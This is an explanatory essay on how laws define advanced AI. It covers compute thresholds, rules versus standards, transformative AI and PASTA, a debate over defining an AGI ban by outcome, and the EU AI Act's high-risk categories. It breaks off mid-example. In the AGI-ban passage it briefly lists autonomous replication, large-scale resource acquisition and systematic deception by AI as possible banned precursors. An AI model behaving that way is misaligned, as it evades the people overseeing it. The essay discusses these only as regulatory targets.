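# How regulators define advanced AI: transformative AI, AGI, compute thresholds and the EU's high-risk categories

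## What a legal definition of advanced AI has to do

A legal definition of advanced AI determines which AI models, products or companies a statute or regulation covers. Any duties to test a model, report accidents or publish safety plans apply only to those within the definition. "Advanced AI" has no settled meaning in computer science or law, and researchers and governments have proposed several definitions since about 2016.

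Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, divides a law's scope into four parts: what it regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when. A definition of advanced AI settles what the law regulates and much of whom it binds, since few companies can afford to train the largest models. Loose wording in the definition can exempt a major laboratory or bring in a university department.

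Loose legal definitions of AI are common. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) collects one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions use wording that would cover a sundial or a dollar-store calculator, and another third regulate or plan for AI without defining it. Flawed wording also spreads from one law to another. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026) traces nearly all the AI definitions in existing and proposed law to four earlier ones, and finds that drafters often copy the wording unchanged into laws with quite different aims.

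### Basic terms

A *model* is the trained program, and a *system* is the product a company builds around one or more models. A chat service, a tutoring app and a recruitment tool may all run on the same model. A law on models binds the developer of that model, while a law on systems can bind every company that sells a product built on it. A *general-purpose model* can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Cavello and colleagues compare the move from narrow to general models to the move from a calculator to a computer, because makers are less able to foresee how people will use a tool that can do more.

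*Training compute* is the total number of operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations; multiplying two numbers is one such operation. This total is different from the speed of a chip, which is the number of operations it can carry out per second. A *compute threshold* is the number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a model. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP, for example, is a one followed by twenty-five zeros.

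Computation itself does no harm, so lawmakers who count FLOP are using a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for what concerns them. The technique is older than AI law. The EU's Digital Services Act identifies the largest online platforms by a threshold of 45 million monthly users, and Cavello and colleagues see compute thresholds as a similar way of catching particular large companies.

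### Sharp rules and vague standards

A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a sharp rule because anyone can tell where the line is. "Drive with reasonable care" is a vague standard, which states the purpose and leaves the line to judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) explains that traffic law needs both, because careless driving takes too many forms for any one measurement to catch. A driver who passes a school at 49 in thick fog obeys the limit but still endangers children. This is *under-inclusion*, where a rule misses cases that its purpose covers. Fining someone for driving at 55 on an empty road at dawn is an example of *over-inclusion*, where a rule covers cases that its purpose doesn't.

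More careful wording helps only up to a point. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word does not settle whether roller skates or an electric toy car are vehicles too, so an official who decides the point is making a choice. Hart called this feature of general words *open texture*. He traced it to lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of facts, which leaves them undecided about what they want in the cases they miss. The council that banned vehicles had considered whether quiet in the park mattered more than the use of cars, but not whether it mattered more than children playing with toys.

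Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) recounts that Hart's critic Lon Fuller went further, holding that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself, even where the case looks clear. Either view poses a problem for drafters of AI law, because unforeseen cases arise every few years. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, legislators hurried to check whether definitions based on the abilities of earlier systems covered programs that generate text and images, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many laws borrow, revised its own definition. Cavello and colleagues note that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that defined its scope by the decisions a system affects, needed no such revision.

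One response is to fix a term's meaning by tying it to a few features. Hart thought this made the law more predictable but had a serious drawback, since it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". He accepted that sharp rules work well where one easily identified fact nearly always outweighs the other circumstances. Killing is such a fact, which is why criminal codes ban killing, with a few exceptions, instead of requiring "due respect for human life". Much of the argument over compute thresholds is about whether training compute comes close to being such a fact.

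Borderline cases raise a second difficulty, the paradox of the heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it seems to follow that no number of grains makes a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) attributes the puzzle to words with blurred boundaries, such as "tall", "old" and "bald". *Law and Language* applies the same reasoning to a law against driving on bald tyres. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber does not make it bald, so by this reasoning no tyre ever becomes bald and nobody can break the law.

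"Advanced", "powerful" and "highly capable" are vague in the same way as "bald" is when applied to a tyre. No single extra training operation turns an ordinary model into an advanced one. A compute threshold draws a line by decree, and two models just above and just below it will be practically alike. Some arbitrariness is unavoidable wherever the line is drawn, so it is a weak objection to any particular number. A better objection would be that models far above the line are harmless or that models far below it are dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that lawmakers in other fields seldom rely on a word like "bald" alone. They either specify a measurement, such as tread depth, or use an openly evaluative term such as "careless", which people can apply only by working out how much care drivers owe to others.

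### When each form is cheaper

The choice between the two forms also depends on cost, and *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) gives the standard economic account. Rules tend to cost more to create, because the authority must work out their content before anyone acts. Standards tend to cost more to use, because each person who wants to obey must work out what the standard requires, and a court must do so again afterwards.

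Suppose a rule costs R to write and r each time someone applies it, and a standard costs S to write and s each time, with R larger than S and s larger than r. Over n applications, the rule is cheaper when n × (s − r) is greater than R − S. Speed limits apply to millions of journeys a day, so a fixed number almost immediately becomes cheaper than a standard. A law on the most capable AI models might bind only a handful of developers, but n also includes the thousands of small firms far from the frontier that have to find out whether the law covers them. A number lets those firms confirm in minutes that it doesn't. However, AI changes quickly, and a legislature that must keep revising its number incurs the cost R each time.

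Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily learn what it requires before they act, and a standard's content is settled only afterwards. He also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law. A legislature can write a rule with several conditions and exceptions, so some of the over-inclusion that critics blame on rules comes from keeping them simple.

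Mixed forms are common. A *rebuttable presumption* sets a sharp line as the default and lets a company prove that it should fall on the other side. In another mixed form, the legislature states a broad standard and a specialised agency turns it into rules, as Hart described for "fair" prices and "safe" systems of work. According to *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), the US Congress usually defines the key term, and the agency then specifies it closely enough to give notice to those affected. The weakness of this approach is that issuing a rule takes far longer than producing a new generation of AI models. Agencies estimate that they need from six months to more than four years to issue a rule, and the Food and Drug Administration puts its own average at three and a half years.

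Leaving the definition to an agency became less secure in 2024, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, as it did in pesticide law, where "pest" includes any organism that the head of the agency declares to be one. Cavello and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that Congress can no longer leave the definitions to agencies.

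### Six tests of a good definition

Legal scholars had long criticised AI definitions as too broad or too vague, but they usually did not explain why a definition must avoid those faults. Schuett set out six tests for a legal definition and tied each to its source in EU or US law, or in good drafting practice.

| Test | What it asks of a definition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusion | It leaves out cases that do not need regulation | Proportionality |
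| Under-inclusion | It takes in the cases that do | Effectiveness |
| Precision | A reader can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Legal certainty (EU); vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandability | It follows ordinary usage, so that people without expertise can in principle apply it | Legal certainty (EU); vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Practicability | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that is typically available | Good legislative practice |
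| Flexibility | It survives technical progress | Good legislative practice |

In Schuett's scoring, definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the first three tests and clearly pass only the flexibility test. He proposes that lawmakers start from the risks they want to reduce and define those by technical approach, application or capability. All three kinds of definition do better on precision, but only those based on applications pass the over-inclusion test, and none passes the under-inclusion test. He therefore recommends combining them, for example in a law on police use of facial recognition systems that are based on a particular training method.

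Schuett concedes that the scoring is subjective, and capabilities score well partly because of the examples, such as whether a machine can physically move objects, which is easy to check. He doubts that any definition of artificial general intelligence could pass, because its defining capability is generality and he expects a definition to be highly vague. He suggests naming narrower abilities that might lead to it, such as a system's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly.

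### Fair notice

Legal definitions most need to be precise when breaking the law carries a penalty. A person who could not have known that an act was forbidden had no chance to avoid the penalty, and a court that settles the law's meaning afterwards in effect imposes a liability that did not clearly exist at the time. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The EU principle of legal certainty similarly requires that people can know precisely what their obligations are.

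Besides giving the public notice, a criminal law must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law*. The First Amendment Encyclopedia adds a third concern where speech is at stake, that people unsure what a law prohibits will avoid saying things it allows. A developer unsure whether its next model is "advanced" might likewise drop a harmless project.

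The 1951 English case *Garner v Burr* shows how a law's purpose and fair notice can conflict over one word. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on the road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed because the law was meant to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage them whatever they carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that both courts knew what "vehicle" means but differed over how far to pursue Parliament's purpose against someone whom the text had not unequivocally warned. Some legal systems resolve this conflict by applying vague criminal laws only in clear cases. In those systems, a drafter who chooses a broad, vague term to cover every dangerous model may end up covering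 only the obvious ones.

It is hard to predict how much vagueness a US court will tolerate. Johnson (2023) argues that the Supreme Court's stated test hardly explains its decisions in vagueness cases. On 9 April 2026 the AI company xAI sued over a Colorado statute that requires developers of "high-risk" systems to take "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination (PPC Land, *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, 2026). One of its four main claims is that the statute is unconstitutionally vague (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). On 27 April, two months before the statute was due to take effect, a magistrate judge stayed its enforcement (Privacy World, *Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The stay does not decide whether the statute's terms are too vague.

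### Five families and four invented cases

Definitions of advanced AI fall into five families.

- By effect: the law covers AI whose consequences for society reach a stated scale, as with "transformative AI", whose effects would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- By ability: the law covers AI that can do certain things, and the most ambitious version is artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks.
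- By use: the law covers AI meant for sensitive purposes, such as those on the EU's high-risk list.
- By compute: the law covers models whose training took more than a set number of operations, most often 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.
- By developer: the law covers companies above a certain size, for example in annual revenue.

The following four cases are invented, and each is awkward for at least one of the families.

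- Case A is a small statistical model that ranks job applicants. It needs almost no compute and has one narrow skill, yet its errors can keep people out of work.
- Case B is a general chat model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP by a firm with $50 million in revenue. The model is large and the company is small.
- Case C is a narrow protein-design model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a fortieth of the compute behind B. It cannot hold a conversation, but a malicious user might try to design a toxin with it.
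- Case D is the best general model of its day, trained with 8×10^25 FLOP by a firm with $20 billion in revenue. Almost anyone drafting a law on the most advanced AI would mean to include it, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would leave it out.

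## Transformative AI: a definition by effect, from 2016

The practice of defining advanced AI by its effects began in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a priority and needed a term for the kind of AI that would matter enough to justify this. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) proposed "transformative AI", which roughly means AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

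A funder choosing between causes wants to know how many people each one affects and how deeply. Karnofsky suggested asking whether developments in a field could rival the most significant in history. He expected that in most fields they could not, but thought that in AI they might. He also thought it a mistake to dismiss such a change as unprecedented, since two such revolutions had occurred in the past 10,000 years or so.

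The definition lets a funder ask what AI might do to the world without settling older disputes about what intelligence is or whether a machine could be conscious. The term also covers more than AGI or superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every field). A system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

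Karnofsky admitted that this first definition left "a great deal of room for judgment", so he added a more detailed one. Under it, AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- AI systems can do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of total wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
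- A technology that itself consists mainly of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The second condition describes an ability and a price but no effect on society. Karnofsky inferred that an economic transformation would probably follow. He called the detailed definition "far from precise" and noted that neither version strictly implies the other. He meant the definition to help people judge for themselves whether transformative AI had arrived, and to support his forecast of at least a 10% chance that it would arrive within twenty years. A forecaster can use a definition this loose because nobody has to decide whether a particular company's product falls under it.

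### Three levels of transformation

Other writers soon used the term in other senses. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without specifying what would count as radical. Another covered any AI between a system for a narrow task and superintelligence. Meanwhile, consultants and governments were describing AI as already "transforming" banking or American life.

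Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone based their own definition on *practically irreversible change*, meaning change that no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, because removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life. Nuclear weapons are another, because they permanently altered how great powers calculate the risks of war. Electricity changed almost every part of life, while nuclear weapons changed a few. The three levels combine this breadth with how extreme the change is.

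| Level | Criterion | Historical comparison | Possible route through AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Could cause practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Mass surveillance; drone swarms |
| Transformative | Could cause practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life; a key sign is a pervasive rise in productivity | Electricity; the internal combustion engine | Language models; automated decision-making |
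| Radically transformative | Meets the criterion above, and could radically change measures of human progress and well-being or reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together perform most economically relevant tasks |

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" corresponds to the top level of this scale, so the term now has two thresholds. An AI technology as important as electricity would be transformative for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but not for Karnofsky. Coefficient Giving's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses the "extremely large magnitude" of the change and distinguishes it from looser talk of "transformative technologies". A statute that used the term without defining it would leave a court to choose between these meanings. In many jurisdictions the court would start from the ordinary meaning of "transformative",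 which may set a lower threshold than either.

### From effect back towards ability

Five years after his first definition, Karnofsky moved part of the way back from defining AI by its effects to defining it by its abilities. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) introduced PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which is any AI system, or collection of systems, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology.

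The argument is that the number of human researchers, which grows slowly, limits the pace of invention. AI that could do their work could also find cheaper ways to make more AI, which would produce more ideas, including ideas for making AI. Karnofsky expected this loop to cause an explosion in scientific progress. He did not think it required AGI, and he hoped the new term would avoid some of the "unnecessary baggage" of the AGI debate.

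Checking whether AI qualifies as PASTA is easier than checking whether it has caused a revolution, because an observer could list the tasks in a research programme and record which ones still need a person. But PASTA would have two faults as a legal threshold. A system that automated everything except laboratory handwork would not qualify, even if it made research many times faster. And because a collection of systems can qualify, several companies' products might together amount to PASTA when no single product did, so it would be unclear who the law applied to.

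### Sixty-nine names for advanced AI

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and sorts them into four groups. Terms in the first group, such as "superintelligence", describe the form of the AI. Those in the second describe the technical route to it, such as copying a human brain in software. Those in the third, including "transformative AI", describe its effects on society. Those in the fourth, including PASTA, describe critical capabilities. Some terms appear in more than one group. "Frontier model", for instance, has one definition based on training compute and others based on capabilities.

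Maas lists six definitions of transformative AI, which differ widely in what they require. One covers advances that could affect society in "significant and hard-to-reverse ways". Another requires software that would multiply the world economy's growth rate by ten. An economy growing at 3% a year would have to grow at 30%, doubling in under three years instead of about twenty-three. This definition assumes that people use the software wherever it would be profitable, so software could qualify even if adoption were slow, but someone would have to estimate the effect of full adoption.

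Definitions vary partly because people want them for different purposes. Maas distinguishes between building AI, studying its impact and regulating it. Definitions by effect work well for studying impact, because they focus on society and make it easier to compare AI with earlier technologies. For regulation, he considers critical capabilities the most promising basis, although many of those terms also need more work before a legislature could use them.

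### The term as a legal test

A law that applied to "transformative AI" would have to connect an effect to a particular model. Effects depend on who uses a model, for what, and in what kind of economy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone observe that whether surveillance technology entrenches authoritarian rule depends more on politics than on the technology. They also find no consensus that any single technology has ever caused a radical transformation alone, since clusters of inventions seem to have done so together. Suppose ten firms release similar models and economic growth triples over the next decade. A regulator would have no obvious way to tell which model was transformative, and would have to treat all ten as covered or none.

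Timing is a greater difficulty. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, drawing partly on the economist Robert Ayres, date the arrival of steam power to 1770–1800 and its application to textiles and railways to 1825–1850. Under a 1770 law on "transformative engines", regulators might not have had a clear case for half a century, and by then the engines would have been everywhere. AI may spread faster because it runs on computers and networks that already exist, but that would also leave less time to respond. Maas concludes that regulators may be able to identify transformative systems only in retrospect, once the economy has widely adopted them. Writing the law early is also difficult, because it is hard to choose the right legal categories before anyone fully understands a technology's effects, a problem Maas discusses separately as the Collingridge dilemma.

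Developers would face the same uncertainty. Maas reports a proposal to add to Schuett's six tests a requirement that people be able to tell whether a definition covers a model before it is released, and ideally before it is developed. A firm planning a training run cannot tell if the answer depends on the state of the world economy ten years later. "Transformative AI" does well on flexibility, since the term mentions no technique that could become obsolete, but it does badly on precision and practicability. A penalty based on it would raise an acute problem of fair notice.

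Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly avoid the timing problem by defining each level by *potential* effects. A law worded this way could apply before any of those effects occurred. But almost any capable general model has some potential to contribute to a transformation, so the law would need to specify how likely the effect must be. A legislature could write "a 10% chance", but there is no agreed method for calculating that chance for a given model, so regulators would have to guess which models the law covers.

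### A lawyer's case against outcome definitions

The same problem arose in a debate about banning AGI. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer with experience in technology companies, criticised proposals that define AGI as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. The piece appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers.

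She mainly argues that a ban must take effect before the harm. If the final outcome defines the forbidden category, nobody can apply the ban until that outcome has occurred, and extinction would leave no one to enforce it. This objection doesn't fit the wording she quotes, because "could lead to" refers to a possibility and not to a completed event, but the objection about guesswork does.

Hernandez gives examples of laws that apply earlier. Under the EU's data protection law, a company can be fined for inadequate security whether or not an intentional breach has occurred. US export law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier's intentions. Her third example, EU product liability, fits less well because a manufacturer can be liable without being at fault, but only once a defective product has caused damage.

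In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a blog post on the obstacles to a ban, tsvibt (2024) asks why a fuzzy definition of AGI would be a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court's mistake over whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that the prospect of prison discourages people from approaching the line. She expects an AGI ban to resemble product safety law, with fines that large companies can treat as a business cost. Their lawyers would look for technically legal ways around it, as multinationals do with tax. She roughly estimates that those companies get away with about 80% of what they attempt, and an AGI ban that failed to that extent would be worthless.

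She proposes banning *precursors*, the specific, measurable things that make the outcome possible. She points to nuclear arms control, which uses figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. For AI she suggests, only as examples, the abilities to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale and deceive systematically. If safety advocates don't define such thresholds, she expects policymakers to settle for whatever is easiest to measure, probably compute, and companies to design around it.

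Her nuclear figures are less like bans than she implies. International inspectors use the plutonium and uranium quantities as benchmarks when accounting for material, and the missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines. They show that officials can use a precise number to decide when to look more closely.

### The replies

One commenter doubted that serious proposals define AGI by outcome, since most they had seen limit training compute or the number of advanced chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim was probably too broad and said she had meant the language of advocacy campaigns. Another commenter argued that a campaign slogan doesn't also have to serve as a legal definition. The US "assault weapons" ban had a simple name, but the statute listed models and features. Hernandez agreed that campaigns can be less precise than laws, but thought advocates need a specific answer ready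 when a legislator asks what they want to prohibit.

The same example also counts against precise lists. A third commenter argued that many of the listed features concerned a rifle's military appearance, and that more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. On this account, the law was clear about what it covered but largely failed in its purpose of reducing gun deaths. The commenter preferred a list of forbidden AI activities with a catch-all for new activities that posed the same danger, backed by governments that understood the threat. Hernandez thought this would fail because companies would lobby to weaken the text and then have their lawyers find a way around whatever remained.

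A lawyer working in Tokyo questioned whether sharp lines prevent avoidance. The lawyer said that Japan's tax authority keeps its lines ambiguous and is quicker than Western authorities to penalise companies that approach them. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but does not consider itself bound by them if a company exploits a loophole in bad faith. This is one practitioner's impression, but it exposes a weakness in Hernandez's tax example, because companies can plan right up to a line only if they know where it is. Hernandez worried that AI companies would move dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The lawyer replied that any global treaty has to deal with that problem.

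Others wanted to start with a deliberately overbroad definition. One commenter proposed narrowing it as knowledge improved, because waiting for an accurate definition uses up the time left to act. Another would treat every system as AGI unless it was verifiably incapable, for example because its developer had trained it only on protein structures. A critic replied that a similar definition of nuclear weapons would include a glass of tap water. The proposal could also be too narrow, because exempting protein models could exclude a system that helps someone design a toxin.

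Maas gives two examples that complicate the argument for sharp precursors. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically placing them in orbit. In the 1990s, US export controls set a limit for "high-performance computers" at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise it six times within a decade as chips improved. Hernandez is right that a legal ban needs something officials can check in advance, but these examples suggest that someone also needs the power to replace the precursor when it stops tracking the danger.

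### Where a definition by effect can help

That person needs to know the precursor's purpose, which a statement of the feared effect can supply. An agency that may revise a threshold also needs a purpose to guide the revision, just as the English appeal court in *Garner v Burr* relied on the purpose of protecting road surfaces when it decided what counted as a vehicle. Binding AI law already refers to effects. The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk", which Hernandez considers workable, refers to reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Other provisions identify the models subject to extra duties.

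A government could also monitor AI's effects by tracking productivity, or the share of wages paid for tasks that AI can do at a similar cost, and begin a review when either changed sharply. The duty would fall on the government rather than on developers, so nobody would risk a penalty for failing to predict the economy. But this trigger would not be reliable, because radical change could come without any milder transformation first, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone warn.

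A definition by effect may be most useful for choosing what to measure. In his reasoning about PASTA, Karnofsky starts with an effect that people fear or hope for, identifies a mechanism that could produce it, and arrives at an ability that someone could test. A regulator could then set a threshold for that ability, such as the share of research tasks that a system completes without human help. Any of these steps could be wrong, but writing them down would show critics which one to dispute.

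Official documents from 2025 and 2026 use the language of transformation more loosely. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from President Trump, who presents "transformative technologies such as artificial intelligence" as a reason for the United States to seek global technological dominance. The phrase supports a case for building AI faster and imposes no duty on anyone. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is closer to Karnofsky's original purpose. Its scenarios are meant to help policymakers plan, and it is labelled "not a statement of policy". The foreword says AI has already transformed software development and cybersecurity, and stresses how uncertain the rest of the transformation is. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, changes confined to those two fields would be narrowly transformative at most.

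### The four cases

Case A, the small model that ranks job applicants, would almost certainly not count as transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone explicitly exclude racial and gender bias in AI from their framework because they think societies can reverse it. A law limited to transformative AI would therefore not protect a rejected applicant, even if the model had seriously wronged that person.

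Whether Case B, the small firm's chat model, counts as transformative would depend on what other companies did, so its developer could not find out by examining the model. Language models as a group might change society as much as electricity did, but this one might contribute almost nothing.

An advantage of defining AI by its effects is that the definition could cover Case C, the protein-design model, despite its narrowness and modest compute. The model could count as narrowly transformative if it permanently changed biological warfare. A single poisoning, however terrible, would probably not meet that criterion, so the law could miss the misuse that makes the model worrying.

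Case D, the best general model of its day, is the most likely to qualify, but even its developer could not be sure. The firm could at least test Karnofsky's condition about jobs and wages by trying the model on tasks from a sample of occupations and comparing the cost with human wages. Much of the world's work is physical, so a model without a robot body might transform office work and still fail the part of the condition that counts jobs. The test would also measure the model's ability rather than its actual effect on society.

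## The EU's high-risk categories: classifying AI by its use

A regulator can find out what a product is for long before anyone knows how it will change society. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, relied on this in April 2021 when it proposed the AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by their use:

- Prohibited practices, such as social scoring by governments.
- High-risk systems, which companies may sell in the EU only if they meet a long list of requirements.
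- Systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- Everything else, for which the Commission merely encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

The risk tiers overlap, although diagrams usually show them as a pyramid. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is a high-risk system and must also disclose that it is a machine.

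Lawmakers decided in advance which kinds of use count as high-risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they assessed the risks in the abstract and then wrote criteria for each level. A system can therefore be high-risk without anyone having measured how much harm it does. Many of the criteria are also abstract, so companies do part of the assessment themselves.

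The Act came into force in August 2024. By then the Parliament and the member states had added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. High-risk systems still take up much more of the text. *The AI Act Primarily Regulates High-Risk AI Systems*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, counts 30 articles on them, six on general-purpose AI and one on prohibited practices.

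A company that provides a high-risk AI system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make sure that people can oversee it. The appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* reports that researchers who supported the Commission's impact assessment estimated the cost for a firm of 50 employees at €216,000 to €319,000 for one product in the first year. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company needs to know in advance whether its product counts as high-risk.

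### The product route

Under the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, classification starts with whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is. The *provider*, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, determines the purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. An organisation that only uses the system is a *deployer*.

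The provider then turns to Article 6 of the Act, which has two routes to high-risk status. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system takes the first route if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is itself a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or its intended use is as a safety component of such a product.
- Those laws require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

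Annex I includes the laws on medical devices, lifts and toys. A program that looks for tumours in scans is typically a medical device that needs outside assessment, so it is high-risk. A program that suggests names for a toy robot is not, because nobody's safety depends on it.

Whether an AI system is high-risk can depend on whether it is a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act's definition of that term in July 2026, partly because the old wording was unclear and risked covering too much. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

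This wording excludes a program that shortens waiting times for a lift but covers one that detects a person caught in the doors. Harder cases remain, because the "unless" means companies must again consider what could go wrong, which the list of harmless functions was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Omnibus also largely exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI in a factory robot can therefore be high-risk under Article 6 while its maker follows the machinery law.

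### The list of uses

Under the second route, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas. This route does not depend on product law.

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance; recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
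| Education | Deciding on admissions; marking students' work |
| Employment | Screening job applicants; allocating tasks by personal traits; monitoring workers |
| Essential services | Deciding on public benefits; scoring creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Assessing the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping to examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping judges to apply the law; influencing how people vote |

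Whether an AI system is on the list depends on its specific use as well as the area it is used in. A tool that screens job applicants is listed, but as the website Burns Media points out, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits is not listed merely because the human resources department uses it. Some uses clearly belong on the list. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that makes predictions for criminal courts, where a person's liberty may depend on the output.

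The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. Adding a ninth area, such as the design of biological molecules, would require a new law.

### The exemption

The 2021 proposal would have made every system on the list high-risk. Negotiators later added an exemption, Article 6(3), for listed systems that do not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider can rely on it if the intended purpose of the system is at least one of the following:

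- To perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning free text into structured data.
- To improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished report.
- To detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A school might check in this way whether a teacher's marks have become harsher.
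- To prepare for an assessment that the list covers, for example by translating documents that an official will read.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Many of the listed uses involve evaluating individuals, so this rule excludes much of the list from the exemption.

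In legal terms, the list works like a rebuttable presumption that a system is high-risk, and the presumption becomes final if the system profiles people. Unusually, the provider can rebut it without persuading anyone. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. In the Omnibus, the European Union kept the duty to register but shortened the form, which no longer requires a summary of the provider's reasons. The public can see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

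The Commission can add or change the exemption's conditions if concrete and reliable evidence shows that some listed systems are not dangerous. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that doing so is necessary to protect people. The exemption is therefore easier to correct than the rest of Article 6.

### Two systems, step by step

Case A, the small statistical model that ranks job applicants, shows how little computing power matters here. The step most likely to cause trouble is the first, deciding whether the model is an AI system. It is one if it learned the weight of each qualification from past hiring data. If a manager set the weights by hand in a spreadsheet, it probably is not, in which case the Act does not apply, even if both versions produce the same ranking.

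If the model in Case A learned its weights, it is high-risk. It is not part of a lift or a medical device, so the product route does not apply, but screening job applicants is on the list under employment. The model evaluates individuals from their personal data, which is profiling, so the provider cannot avoid the classification by arguing that the ranking only prepares for a human decision. The provider therefore owes the same kinds of duties as the maker of a far more complex high-risk system.

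The second example is a company that pays for a general chatbot to help its staff write emails. The developer sells the chatbot as an all-purpose assistant, which is not a listed use, so transparency duties apply but the chatbot is not high-risk. Then a personnel manager starts pasting in CVs and asking for a shortlist.

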